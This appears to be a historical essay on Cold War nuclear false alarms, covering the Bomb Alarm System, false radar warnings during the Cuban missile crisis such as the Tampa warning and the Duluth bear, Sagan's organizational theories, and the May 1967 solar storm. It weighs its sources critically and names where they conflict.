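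As long as a sensor was healthy it sent a steady tone down its line. If it detected the double flash, it replaced the tone with two others, each lasting a second. This left plenty of time, because a blast wave needs most of a minute to travel 11 miles. Every couple of minutes a control center asked the equipment on each line for its status, and displays at SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon showed the answers as colored lights:

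- Green meant that the steady tone was still arriving, so the sensor and its connection were intact.
- Yellow meant that the tone had stopped, because of a fault or because something had destroyed the sensor.
- Red meant that the sensor had reported a nuclear explosion.

After a red signal, the computer checked every sensor again, and any new yellow lights probably marked sensors that the blast had destroyed. If Power had had this display in November 1961, green lights at Thule would have meant that the radars had only lost their communication lines, while yellow lights would have left him almost as uncertain as before.

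The designers had planned for shared faults. They connected the three sensors at each target to three different control centers, so that losing one center would not cut off a site. Any station that went 2.5 minutes without a request sent its status unprompted, and because only the stations beyond a broken line would do this, their messages showed where the break was. An operator could also set off flashbulbs inside a sensor to test the whole chain. The system was meant to guard against failures like the 1961 loss of contact, but it ran on commercial lines, and in November 1965 a large power failure in the northeastern United States left 13 sites unable to report an explosion. According to NORAD's history for 1966, investigators first suspected that the sites had lost power, then found that relay stations had. Western Union began installing diesel generators at all its major relay stations.

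Chiles adds that the system falsely indicated explosions in Arizona and South Carolina during the same power failure. NORAD's account mentions only the silent sites. If Chiles is right, the red signal was less reliable than its designers intended.

### The crash near Thule in 1968

On January 21, 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the ice about seven miles from the Thule radar station. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* confirms that the plane had been secretly monitoring the radar site.

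In some accounts, SAC briefly believed that an enemy had bombed Thule. Wentworth, a contributor to a website on Cold War communications, heard one version from a friend who had worked in the base's submarine cable building. In it, the plane struck the Bomb Alarm cable, a false report of a nuclear explosion reached the United States, and SAC went on higher alert until the base restored its outgoing communications.

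There are several reasons to doubt this. Wentworth's story appeared in 2002, after his friend's death, and he offers no document to support it. The museum says the system closed in 1967, although its dates are not reliable enough to settle the matter, and NORAD still listed 99 monitored areas on January 1 of that year. The stronger objection is technical. A cut cable stops the steady tone, which should have produced a yellow light, whereas a red light required two particular tones in the right order. Part of the story may still be true, since Wentworth also reports that the base ordered all outgoing communications shut down after the crash. An unexplained silence from Thule would have worried SAC even if every sensor was working.

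Mental Floss treats the false alarm as something that might have happened if the crash had set off a nuclear explosion. It wrongly describes the sensors as radiation detectors, but the scenario is serious. SAC had three ways to learn whether Thule was still there: the ordinary lines, the Bomb Alarm sensors and the B-52 overhead. The B-52 was supposed to be an independent check on the base, but it was also the most likely source of an accidental nuclear explosion there. Such an explosion could have cut the lines, turned the sensors red and destroyed the bomber, so that all three would have pointed to an attack.

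Mental Floss goes too far in concluding that the United States would have responded in kind. Officers could still have checked the radars in Alaska and England, which would have shown no missiles, and the rest of the Bomb Alarm map if it was still running. But SAC expected a real attack to hit the radars first, so a few quiet minutes elsewhere would not have ruled one out.

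## False warnings in the Cuban missile crisis from command logs and unit histories

In October 1962 American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The BMEWS radars all faced north, and the United States had no radar in place to detect a launch from the south. Within two weeks the Air Force put together a second warning net, code-named Falling Leaves, which produced at least three false warnings during the crisis. A separate alarm, unrelated to the warning net, went off after a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear.

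Most of what the public knows about Falling Leaves comes from Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, who used the warning posts' log books, unit histories and interviews with the operators for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012), a blog post, reproduces long passages of the book. Much earlier, the Air Force historians McMullen, Volan and colleagues described in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* how the command that supplied NORAD with interceptors and radars had moved its forces. They say in the foreword that they did not try to assess the experience because they were writing too soon after it.

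### Three radars pointed at Cuba

RCA crews operated the first radar, at Moorestown, New Jersey. The radar began watching Cuba on October 24, and the Air Defense Command hurried to convert two more radars as a check on it. The command added display equipment from a site in Alaska to a space-tracking radar at Laredo, Texas, and converted an aircraft-search radar at Thomasville, Alabama.

Neither Laredo nor Thomasville was ready for the worst days of the crisis. Laredo began operating on October 28, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. McMullen and colleagues write that the Sperry Corporation finished converting Thomasville on October 29, using equipment from two stations in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and that a task force took over the radar before dawn on October 30. Moorestown therefore spent its first four days without a second radar to check its readings.

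The two accounts give different impressions of how well the net worked. McMullen and colleagues report that Sperry finished on schedule and mention no faults. Sagan found in the logs that Thomasville was out of action for more than 16 percent of the emergency because it lacked spare parts and maintenance instructions. Counting from October 30 to December 5, when the Air Force dismantled the equipment, that would be about six days. Laredo had similar shortages, poorly trained contractor crews, and no quick way to test whether its radar was working properly. In a comment on Kelly's post, a former Thomasville repairman remembers the radar running better than ever once the parts arrived. That is compatible with the logs if most of the outages came early.

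Thomasville had a permanent voice line to the BMEWS display center in Colorado Springs, so an operator could report an attack within seconds. But in the first days, a classified written message took more than two hours to travel between the site and its headquarters, so a document that might explain a radar echo could arrive long after the reported missile was due to hit.

### A test launch without notice

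Some rockets launched from Cape Canaveral flew over Cuba, and in November 1960 debris from one reportedly killed a cow there. In October 1962 the Pentagon postponed every launch on such a path, including one of a Thor missile due on October 24, so that nobody in Cuba would mistake a test for an attack.

Nobody thought to tell the operators of the new American radars about the test launches that went ahead. On the afternoon of October 26, a Titan II ICBM left Florida on a test flight toward the South Atlantic and appeared without warning on Moorestown's screens. The operators expected at most five minutes between detecting a missile from Cuba and its impact in the southern United States. They needed a few minutes to see that the Titan was heading southeast and that the computer predicted no impact in the country. NORAD had also recognized the 1960 moonrise as a false alarm from the lack of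 a predicted impact, but it had more time then.

Colonel William Watts of the 9th Aerospace Defense Division, which had planned Falling Leaves, flew to Florida to explain the problem, and by the next day the test center had changed its rules for announcing launches. Sagan found no later alarm caused by an American ICBM test.

Another test that day could have alarmed only the Soviet Union. At 4 a.m. crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas ICBM on a flight scheduled before the crisis, while other crews nearby were fitting nuclear warheads to the other missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's finding that leaders in Washington did not know about the launch. The Soviet Union had no warning satellites in 1962 and would not have warning radars for another eight years, so it had few ways of detecting the launch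 in time to mistake it for an attack. It could have learned of the launch by other means, and a late or incomplete report might have been harder to interpret than a radar track.

### The missile bound for Tampa

The most serious warning came shortly before 9 a.m. on Sunday, October 28. Alan Phillips, who follows Sagan where accounts differ, describes it in a list of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Moorestown was running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. The confused operators reported to NORAD by voice line that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

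NORAD alerted its whole command. Then 9:02 passed without an explosion, and Moorestown's operators reported what had happened.

Phillips does not explain how the operators came to combine the tape with the satellite. Most likely, each made up for what the other lacked. Operators who know that a tape is running expect to see a missile that does not exist, but the satellite's real echo could persuade them that something was there. A satellite's path does not normally end in Florida, but the tape could supply a place and time of impact. The moon alarm and the Titan alarm had stopped because they lacked an impact prediction, but this warning included one precise to the minute.

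Moorestown's distance from Cuba was another reason to doubt the warning, although it would have been hard to take into account in five minutes. The site is nearly 1,300 miles from western Cuba, and the curve of the Earth hides everything at that distance until it has climbed well over 100 miles. By a rough calculation, a missile fired at Tampa on the path that takes the least energy would peak at about 90 miles, so it would have been visible from Moorestown only on a steeper path.

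Moorestown's operators also had not received the routine information about satellite passes, because the facility that provided it had other work for the duration of the crisis. Phillips does not name the facility, but the Air Force had switched Laredo's radar from tracking space objects to watching for missiles, so the effort to detect launches from Cuba probably left fewer people and sensors to identify satellites.

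What the forces did in those minutes is less clear. Phillips writes that the alarm ended before anyone had taken irrevocable action, and he describes no order to SAC's bombers. The radar sites had direct lines to SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon, so SAC presumably heard the warning too. SAC had been at DEFCON 2 since October 24 and had already taken many of the steps such a warning might otherwise have prompted.

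Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* gives the people involved in the Tampa alarm too much credit by including it among cases in which human common sense was the last line of defense. The operators passed on the false warning, and on Phillips's account nobody had rejected it by 9:02. It was shown to be false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. NORAD's officers deserve credit for not doing anything drastic, but they had only a few minutes to act.

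Waiting for the explosion is a crude test, but it works well for a single missile with a short flight. The doubt lasts only minutes, and even if the warning is true, the country loses one place and keeps nearly all its forces. Waiting would have looked far more dangerous if the tape had simulated a large attack on SAC's bases. NORAD could have checked Tampa with the Bomb Alarm System, in operation since September 1, or by telephone. Phillips does not mention which it used.

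### A second radar, and a second satellite

At 5:26 that afternoon Laredo reported two possible missiles over Georgia after its operators misidentified a satellite. NORAD's staff thought the call came from Moorestown, which they considered more reliable than the new station at Laredo, and Moorestown did not contradict it. By the time they told NORAD's commander, nobody had reported an impact, and NORAD gave the warning "low credence".

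The Air Force had set up Laredo partly to check Moorestown's reports. On its first day, October 28, Laredo sent a false warning that was taken more seriously because NORAD attributed it to Moorestown. A second radar helps only if the people receiving the reports know which radar each one comes from. Sagan dates Laredo's start to the night of October 28 to 29, so the warning may have come before the station formally began work.

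In another comment under Kelly's post, a former operator at Thomasville recalls a launch warning there that the crew quickly recognized as false, but he gives no date. If he is right, the crisis produced at least one more radar alarm than the three Sagan found.

An earlier false alarm may have occurred on October 24, when a Soviet spacecraft exploded in orbit. Bernard Lovell, who directed the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England, wrote in 1968 that the explosion led the United States to believe a massive ICBM attack was under way. The claim is physically plausible, since satellites and rocket fragments had set off both radar fans at Thule and Clear in 1961. But according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, NORAD's command post logs for those days were still classified when Phillips compiled his list. He found records only of the explosion and of an October 31 notice to tracking stations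 about the debris. Lovell may have heard about a real alarm, or he may have exaggerated a worrying radar echo.

### The bear at Duluth

On October 22, hours before President Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on television, the Air Defense Command sent 161 interceptors from 28 squadrons to 16 other bases, so that a Soviet strike could not hit them all at their home bases. The interceptors carried nuclear weapons, the first time the command had ordered its aircraft to fly with them. An article by NORAD's command historian, Lance Blyth (American Historical Association, 2014), gives slightly different figures of 155 aircraft and 20 bases. The dispersal could look like the start of a war to people on the ground. One member of a California air division who heard the jets leave remembered wondering "if they had a BMEWS warning".

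The interceptors included F-106s, single-seat jets whose nuclear rockets could destroy a formation of bombers. A third of each squadron stood ready to take off within 15 minutes. A "flush" order meant getting those aircraft airborne before missiles hit the base and landing them elsewhere.

Close to midnight on October 25, a guard at the Duluth Sector Direction Center, an air-defense headquarters in Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence. Sabotage alarms went off across the region and sent out dozens of armed squads. McMullen and colleagues report that investigators decided the intruder was a large animal, "probably a bear".

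When the klaxon sounded at Duluth, the 11th Fighter-Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal and ordered its alert aircraft to take off as a precaution. Controllers recalled the F-106s before any had left the ground, and the base then changed its klaxon system so that the mistake could not recur.

In the better-known version, the aircraft are at Volk Field in Wisconsin, about 200 miles south of Duluth. Sagan tells it in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021). Someone had wired the alarm at Volk wrongly, so the Duluth sabotage alert set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, and they started their engines. An officer telephoned Duluth, learned that the alarm was false, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. In NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, the commander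 blocks the plane's way with his car.

There is good evidence that F-106s taxied at Duluth. McMullen and colleagues cite a report by the 343rd Fighter Group, the squadron's parent unit, which had no reason to invent an embarrassing mistake by its own crews. In 2008 Tom Rivers, who had been an F-106 crew chief at Duluth, described the night in the online thread *Duluth*, started by bhenry (2007). Eight aircraft with nuclear weapons left the alert shelter, he wrote, and the first had turned onto the runway when he noticed that its afterburner had not lit. A radio call brought them all back, with "no chase car involved". Rivers misremembers the alert level, which was DEFCON 3 for air-defense forces, but his account closely matches the official history, which he probably never saw.

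The Volk Field version is harder to check. The official history describes problems at Volk in some detail, including a hangar door 18 inches too low for an F-106, but does not mention a scramble there. However, Sagan worked from declassified documents, and nuclear-armed F-106s were certainly at the field. Racket also quotes Dan Barry, a pilot who waited on the tarmac there and remembered "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles". Both bases may have reacted to the same alarm. Alternatively, because the 11th Squadron had aircraft at both Duluth and Volk that night, a later writer could easily have moved its story from one base to the other.

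The cause of the false alarm matters more than its location in judging how far people or the design were at fault. Sagan blames the wiring. The official history blames a signal that the crews could not recognize, which is a fault in both design and training. Rivers heard that someone who meant to call the Air Police had sounded the scramble horn instead. In all three accounts, pilots received a warning about one intruder as a possible order to take off, and someone stopped them by radio or by car.

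The aircraft in both versions were interceptors, and the purpose of flushing them was to keep them safe, so neither version describes coming close to a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Rivers wrote that a takeoff "would not have started WWIII". Sagan agrees that it would have taken many more steps, but he considers it risky in itself that a single pilot would have controlled each weapon in the air. Blyth, writing for the American Historical Association, notes that NORAD's rules required pilots to try to divert a Soviet or Cuban aircraft in American airspace before attacking it.

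### Alarms that went no further

The bear's alarm was one of several, though it went further than most. McMullen and colleagues mention that temporary losses of power or communications also set off sabotage alarms, all groundless. On October 25 a radar station on the Pine Tree Line, a chain of radars across Canada, lost its communication lines to its headquarters at Sault Ste Marie. Its commander got through by commercial telephone and arranged for a transport plane to circle overhead as a radio relay, but technicians restored the lines before it was needed. In 1961 SAC had begun readying its bombers after its own lines went dead.

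According to another comment under Kelly's post, a guard at Thomasville shot at a mule in a cornfield because it would not halt. Nobody there remembers any aircraft starting up. The guards were about equally nervous at both sites, but the alarm at Duluth also reached an airfield with nuclear-armed jets.

Many of the mistakes happened because one organization did not tell another what it was doing. The Titan crew had not told Moorestown. On October 23 SAC dispersed B-47 bombers to several airfields, including Duluth, without warning the people who ran them. The air-defense region there lacked some of the SAC routes it needed to let the bombers pass safely through its defenses. In Florida, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Agency closed the airspace to civilian flights that lacked military approval, which McMullen and colleagues credit with preventing many needless scrambles.

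In early November the command introduced a new procedure for reporting sabotage. A sentry's first report went through a central security office to the command posts, and a second report had to follow if a quick investigation did not rule out sabotage. An airman soon tested the procedure accidentally by taking a short cut through a restricted area, and it worked. The historians do not link the procedure to Duluth, but it addressed the same weakness by separating the first suspicion from the response.

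### Two theories of dangerous systems

Sagan studied these incidents to test two theories about organizations that handle dangerous technology. One of them, high reliability theory, holds that well-run organizations can make dangerous systems safe. It came largely from researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations with very few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to backup equipment and staff, constant training, authority for the people on the spot, a habit of learning from errors, and leaders who put safety first.

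The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes fail badly, however careful its managers are. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so fast that there is little time to intervene. Backups may even make things worse, because they add parts that can interact.

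Falling Leaves was a useful test for Sagan because the two theories led him to expect different things from it. If high reliability theory is right, the three radars should have caught each other's mistakes. The official after-action reports fit that expectation, since they mention no serious false warnings and recommend setting up the same system in another crisis. The logs and interviews fit it much less well, because they show three false warnings. From this and other cases, Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear weapons supports normal accident theory more strongly, even though he called the safety record extraordinary.

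Both sides replied in 1994. Perrow welcomed the book as an extension of his theory. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that his group had described how certain organizations achieved unusual reliability and had never promised that others could make accidents impossible by copying them. In Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon groups Sagan with Bruce Blair, who wrote on accidental nuclear war the same year as Sagan, and contrasts them with earlier deterrence theorists, who mostly assumed that governments act as single rational decision-makers.

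La Porte's objection has some merit. Moorestown was four days into its mission on October 28, and Laredo had barely started, so neither resembles the practiced crews from which the Berkeley group drew its ideas. Mistakes by an improvised organization are weak evidence against a theory about well-run ones. But governments improvise most in a crisis, when a false alarm is also most dangerous, and a theory that covers only settled routines would not apply then.

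The harder disagreement is about what a harmless false alarm proves. Perrow's supporters can cite the radar crew's failure in the Tampa warning as evidence, while La Porte's can cite the recovery, since the alarm ended without a launch. The coupling was looser than normal accident theory requires for a catastrophe, because nobody had to act before 9:02. The theory explains the cause better, since a tape and a satellite that were each harmless alone combined to mislead trained people.

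Evidence about learning distinguishes the theories more clearly. After the Titan alarm, the Air Force changed its rules within a day, as high reliability theory would predict. But a satellite caused trouble at Laredo less than nine hours after one had helped cause the trouble at Moorestown. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes another false warning in 1979, caused by an exercise tape on a NORAD computer. The Tampa incident in 1962 had already shown those who heard about it the danger of running a simulation on live equipment. If the after-action reports left that incident out, people at NORAD in the 1970s had little chance of learning from it.

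### Why the official histories are quiet

McMullen and colleagues describe Falling Leaves in a chapter about the air division that owned the Thomasville radar, which was not yet working on October 28. Moorestown and Laredo were outside the chapter's subject. That the chapter omits the Tampa warning is therefore no evidence against it, and the official historians did not necessarily hide anything.

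NORAD's historians had less excuse, but they wrote for a different purpose. Blyth reports that the command's half-yearly history gave the crisis six of its 88 pages. His predecessors were interested in what the command had to do and whether it had enough aircraft, crews and heated buildings to do it, so a warning that ended at 9:02 with no aircraft lost was not a major event to them.

Another explanation is that different people knew different things. In a 2014 review on the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with explaining that official accounts of nuclear accidents contradict each other because the people who worried about the weapons' safety were not the people in charge of them. Something similar may have happened with the radars. The operators at Moorestown wanted launch information on call for every sensor, while the after-action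 report recommended reusing the system.

Command logs avoid some of the effects of hindsight, because people wrote them on the day without knowing the outcome. But they seldom record what the officers believed. Sagan filled in some of the missing reactions from interviews, in which operators described their shock some three decades later, knowing that the missile had been a Titan launched from Florida. Summaries of the records also introduce small errors. The list published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calls the Vandenberg missile a Titan, although Sagan identifies it as an Atlas, and wrongly says that the Florida Titan flew toward the Pacific.

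The largest gap in the record is on SAC's side. SAC wrote a secret history of the crisis in 1963. When the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, the Air Force took more than 13 years to answer and another five to settle the appeal. The Air Force released the history in 2008 with passages still cut, and Burr introduces that version in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*.

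## The May 1967 solar storm in a scientific reconstruction

On May 23, 1967, radio noise from the sun reached the radars at all three BMEWS sites and looked like jamming, the noise an enemy transmits to drown out real echoes. Historians of the Cuban crisis can read the warning posts' logs, but the best records of this alarm are astronomical. Observatories measured the sun almost minute by minute, while most of what is known about NORAD and SAC that day comes from people's memories decades later. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) combines the two kinds of evidence. Delores Knipp is a space physicist and retired Air Force officer, and several of her co-authors had served in the Air Weather Service, whose forecasters they credit with calming the alarm.

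### Three flares around midday

A solar flare is a sudden release of magnetic energy above a group of sunspots. Its X-rays, light and radio waves reach the Earth in about eight minutes. A large and unusually complex sunspot group came into view around May 18, and on May 23 it produced three flares in less than two hours, around midday in Colorado.

The first of the three flares peaked in X-rays at 18:17 Universal Time and was modest. The second, at 18:46, was about 20 times as strong, and for a few minutes observers at Sacramento Peak in New Mexico could photograph it in ordinary white light, which is rare. The third peaked at 19:53 with less than half the X-ray strength of the second, but its radio burst was by far the largest.

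These differences matter because the flares harmed two military systems differently. Knipp told CBS News (*Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*) that the second burst degraded the communications SAC used to reach its aircraft and the third degraded BMEWS. X-rays knock electrons off atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the extra electrons absorb the short-wave signals SAC relied on for long-distance communication. That same afternoon, a receiver in California lost a 15-megahertz (MHz) time signal from Colorado. The BMEWS radars worked at 440 MHz, where this absorption hardly matters, but the sun's radio noise could enter their receivers directly.

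In *Benchmarks*, an anniversary article in a geology magazine, Pratt (2017) writes that the radars failed before the largest burst. The sequence of events Knipp gave CBS News fits the solar measurements better, but no published radar log confirms either account.

### How strong the burst was

Astronomers measure solar radio noise in solar flux units, each equal to 10⁻²² watts per square meter per hertz. An Air Force observatory at Sagamore Hill, Massachusetts, recorded the May 23 burst at five frequencies, and its staff published the results in *The great burst of May 23, 1967*. The peak ranged from 23,000 units at 8,800 MHz to about 370,000 at 606 MHz. The quiet sun emits about 75 units near 1,060 MHz, according to *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation* (Marqué, Klein and colleagues, 2018).

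Nobody measured the sun's radio output at 440 MHz, the frequency the radars used. Knipp and colleagues consider it "virtually certain" that the burst was extreme there too. Some caution is reasonable, because a burst can be strong in only a narrow band. One in November 2015 reached 157,000 units at 1,060 MHz but only about 1,000 at 610 MHz and 6,000 at 1,415 MHz. In 1967, however, the noise was extreme on both sides of 440 MHz, at 606 MHz and at 184 MHz, where it went off the scale of a civilian instrument.

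Knipp and colleagues call the May 1967 burst the largest solar radio burst of the twentieth century, though only at specific frequencies. At 1,415 MHz it reached 85,000 solar flux units, and *Extreme solar events* (Cliver and colleagues, 2022) lists a burst in April 1973 that was nearly twice as strong. Old rankings are also unreliable because strong bursts overload the instruments. In *Cause and Extent of the Extreme Radio Flux Density*, Gary (2019) found that the Air Force's reports from Sagamore Hill recorded a December 2006 burst of about a million units as 13,000. Such errors make old bursts look weaker than they were, so they do not undermine the case that the sun disturbed the radars.

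### How the sun blinds a radar

A radar can detect a missile only if the echo stands out from the noise in its receiver. Marqué and colleagues calculate the sun's contribution to that noise by multiplying its flux by the antenna's effective collecting area and the receiver's bandwidth. For an ordinary air traffic radar, which has a collecting area of about three square meters, noise from the quiet sun is close to a cautious threshold for interference. The 2015 burst exceeded that threshold by a factor of about 2,500. Radars in Belgium, Sweden and Norway showed nonexistent aircraft in a line toward the sun, and Sweden closed part of its airspace.

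Thule's search antennas were much larger. If each beam used a quarter of one screen, and the 1967 burst was as strong at 440 MHz as at 606 MHz, then by a rough calculation the sun in the middle of a beam would have added at least a million times as much noise as the receiver itself produced. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar's range shrinks with the fourth root of the noise. A millionfold increase would cut a range of 3,000 miles to about 100 miles.

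The sun was probably not in the middle of the radar beam at most sites. Knipp and colleagues write that the setting sun was visible to all the BMEWS radars late that day, and that Thule was particularly well aligned with it. The sun was above the horizon at all three sites when the largest burst peaked, but by a rough calculation it was setting only in England, where it was between one and two degrees up. At Thule it was nearly 30 degrees up in the southwest, while the search antennas pointed just above the horizon toward the Arctic and northern Europe. At Clear it was late morning, and the sun was more than 40 degrees up.

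At Thule and Clear, most of the noise must therefore have entered through the side and back lobes, the directions in which an antenna is weakly sensitive. Knipp and colleagues also mention this route. If those lobes were 10,000 times less sensitive than the main beam, and the burst was ten times weaker at 440 MHz than at 606, the sun would still have added about ten times the receiver's own noise and cut the radar's range almost in half. The explanation is therefore still possible, but only if the burst was exceptionally strong. A log of when each radar recovered would be a good test, because Fylingdales should have recovered soon after the sun set there at about 20:15.

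### Why it looked like jamming

In the early 1960s SAC expected an enemy to strike the warning radars first, and jamming would blind them without explosives. According to Knipp and colleagues, commanders viewed full-scale jamming of surveillance sensors as a potential act of war.

Three radars in Alaska, Greenland and England were very unlikely to break down independently on the same afternoon. Anyone watching the displays had good reason to assume a single cause, and the Soviet Union was an obvious candidate. SAC had also just had trouble with its aircraft communications, which an attacker would want to disrupt too. The United States had no warning satellites in regular service that could have shown whether missiles were being launched. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade of BMEWS as fully operational only on May 15, so its staff were working with new equipment, as in 1960. War broke out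 in the Middle East two weeks later, and tensions there were already rising.

Specialists knew that radio emissions from the sun could look like jamming. In February 1942 British army radars picked up what seemed to be German jamming, and the physicist J. S. Hey worked out that it came from the sun. Cliver and colleagues treat this as the discovery of solar radio bursts. Hey published his finding in 1946.

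Knipp and colleagues describe suspected jamming and mention no reported missiles, so the episode resembles SAC's loss of contact in 1961 more than the Tampa warning in 1962. Some later writers make the alarm more specific than it was. Astronomy's *May 23, 1967* (2026), for example, says the military interpreted the interference as an incoming Soviet attack.

### The forecasters in the mountain

The Air Weather Service had supplied the Air Force and Army with ordinary weather forecasts. After Sputnik it sent a few officers to take advanced degrees in solar and related sciences, and in late 1962 it began testing solar predictions, partly to support NORAD's radars. The sun and the aurora had already interfered with some of those radars. The Solar Forecast Center opened in Colorado Springs in the autumn of 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. It soon moved into NORAD's new bunker in Cheyenne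 Mountain and began working around the clock. Allan Ramsay, Knipp's co-author, helped write its first forecasting manual, dated April 1, 1966.

By May 1967 the center received observations from six sites, four in the United States and one each in Greece and the Philippines. It issued a main forecast at 21:00 Universal Time and supplements at 03:00, 09:00 and 15:00. The largest burst fell between two of these forecasts, so NORAD had to get its explanation another way.

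According to Pratt, the duty forecaster, Captain Arnold Snyder, had noted at the morning briefing that the sunspot group might interfere with communications. Later that day the ordinary weather forecaster next door told him that NORAD's command post wanted to know about any solar activity. In *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), a press release from the American Geophysical Union, Snyder remembers answering, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," and then giving the details more calmly. NORAD also learned that all three radar sites were in sunlight. None of these accounts gives the time of the question or the answer.

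The center also issued a bulletin that day forecasting a worldwide geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, within 36 to 48 hours. The storm began as forecast, about 40 hours after the flares, too late to have caused the alarm. It disrupted radio in the polar regions for days and brought the northern lights as far south as New Mexico. National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* attributes the radar trouble to charged particles and geomagnetic disturbances, confusing the storm with the radio noise that had arrived two days earlier.

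### What is claimed about the bombers

Knipp and colleagues write that it appears the bombers "did not take to the skies but were nonetheless positioned to do so", and that the forecasters' information let the engines cool as the aircraft returned to normal alert. SAC's exercises had four levels, in which crews ran to their aircraft, started the engines, taxied to the runway, or took off. Running engines would mean at least the second level, which SAC's crews also reached in June 1980. Pratt writes that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, but that there are no detailed accounts from the individual bases.

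Knipp and colleagues base their account of the engines on online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who commanded the forecasting detachment and died in late 2015. Some of the authors were also present or took part in the later analysis. These witnesses knew the forecasting center well, but they were far from the runways, and people writing tributes to a colleague have little reason to question how much his work mattered.

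The oldest written evidence is more cautiously worded. Citrone (1995), in *USAF Space Weather Support*, a conference paper based on Air Weather Service documents from the early 1980s, calls the event a "near incident". Citrone writes that the service notified NORAD in real time, while outside agencies that knew nothing of the solar conditions made "uninformed decisions". The passage does not mention bombers. Knipp and colleagues also infer from it that the decision went to the highest levels of government, but Citrone says only that the warning systems, in general, have a bearing on decisions at those levels.

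Al Buckles, SAC's emergency action controller on duty near Omaha, told National Geographic that he and senior officers were on the telephone with NORAD and the Pentagon as soon as they heard of the interference. After about ten minutes they decided that the cause was natural, and nobody called the president. Buckles had no stake in the forecasters' reputation, so his account is valuable evidence that officers suspected jamming and held the telephone conference. The magazine also describes loaded aircraft awaiting orders, but SAC always had some aircraft in that state, so the account is less useful on how the bombers responded.

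Pratt writes that commanders took up to an hour to be confident of the cause and return the forces to normal alert. Both accounts may be right, if SAC decided quickly and then took longer to stand the crews down.

William DuHart, who worked as an observer at the forecasting center, writes in an entry for the Peterson Air and Space Museum's *Galaxy of Stars Honor Roll* (2025) that the two countries were "on the brink of nuclear war" and that aircraft were awaiting takeoff orders. He was well placed to know what Snyder did, but he credits Knipp's research with making the story public, so his entry is not independent evidence about the bombers.

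### How close it came

Knipp and colleagues argue that launching the bombers would have been dangerous because the disturbed radio links might have prevented a recall, and crews had orders to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure in Fryklund's account of 1961, under which a radio blackout would have sent the bombers home. Recall would have become critical only after an attack order. Their other concern, that a mass takeoff would have looked very threatening to the Soviet Union, is more convincing.

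Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the claim that the forecasters averted a disaster, but Knipp has expressed the most important doubt about it. She called the event "a really near miss" in Gizmodo's *A Solar Flare Almost Sparked a Nuclear War in 1967*, but she told CBS News that she did not know whether the country was on the verge or whether "cooler heads" prevailed all along. She also did not know whether launching more aircraft required the president's approval.

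Based on the public evidence, officers probably suspected jamming, and some crews plausibly went to their aircraft. None of that evidence shows that anyone able to order a nuclear strike believed an attack had begun, so it supports a false alarm much better than a near miss.

### What ended the alarm

The command post's question to the weather staff suggests that someone at NORAD already suspected the sun before Snyder answered, perhaps because of the morning briefing. Snyder then reported a flare at the right time. NORAD could use the telephone conference to pass the explanation to SAC while SAC was still deciding what to do.

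Snyder recalls that the "jamming" weakened as the sun's radio emission did, but this probably happened after SAC had made its decision and served as confirmation. If Buckles's ten minutes are right, SAC decided before the burst faded, since strong radio emission from the flares continued for hours, although nobody knows how long it was strong enough to affect the radars.

Even without the forecasters, the noise would have faded and no missiles would have landed. But SAC's bombers had less than 15 minutes to escape a real attack, so its commander might have launched them as a precaution. The forecasters may well have prevented that launch, which is a considerable achievement, though the launch would still have been many steps short of nuclear war.

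The forecasters' success also owed much to the Air Force having put them beside the command post about a year earlier. Communication beyond the command post was weaker. Knipp told CBS News that the forecasters were still trying to convince the chain of command while SAC was readying more aircraft, and that information from NORAD and SAC "apparently was crossing at the Pentagon".

### Military space weather after 1967

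Within months of the storm, the Air Weather Service set up a section to forecast upper-atmosphere conditions for systems that depended on them, starting with an over-the-horizon radar covering Eurasia. In late 1968 it presented a plan to combine its solar and space monitoring in one Space Environment Support System. The forecast center moved in 1973 to Offutt Air Force Base, SAC's home, mainly for the computers there, which also put its forecasters closer to the bombers' commanders. Citrone credits the 1967 incident with persuading the Air Force that it needed such forecasting. Knipp and colleagues agree but add that the military's growing reliance on satellites sustained the funding. A Russian-born colleague told Knipp that Soviet funding for solar research also rose sharply after the storm.

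The same kind of interference occurred again on July 15, 2002. This time, Air Force forecasters directly warned an operational unit, a space operations group, of a flare with strong radio bursts. A NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had shown incoming objects that did not exist.

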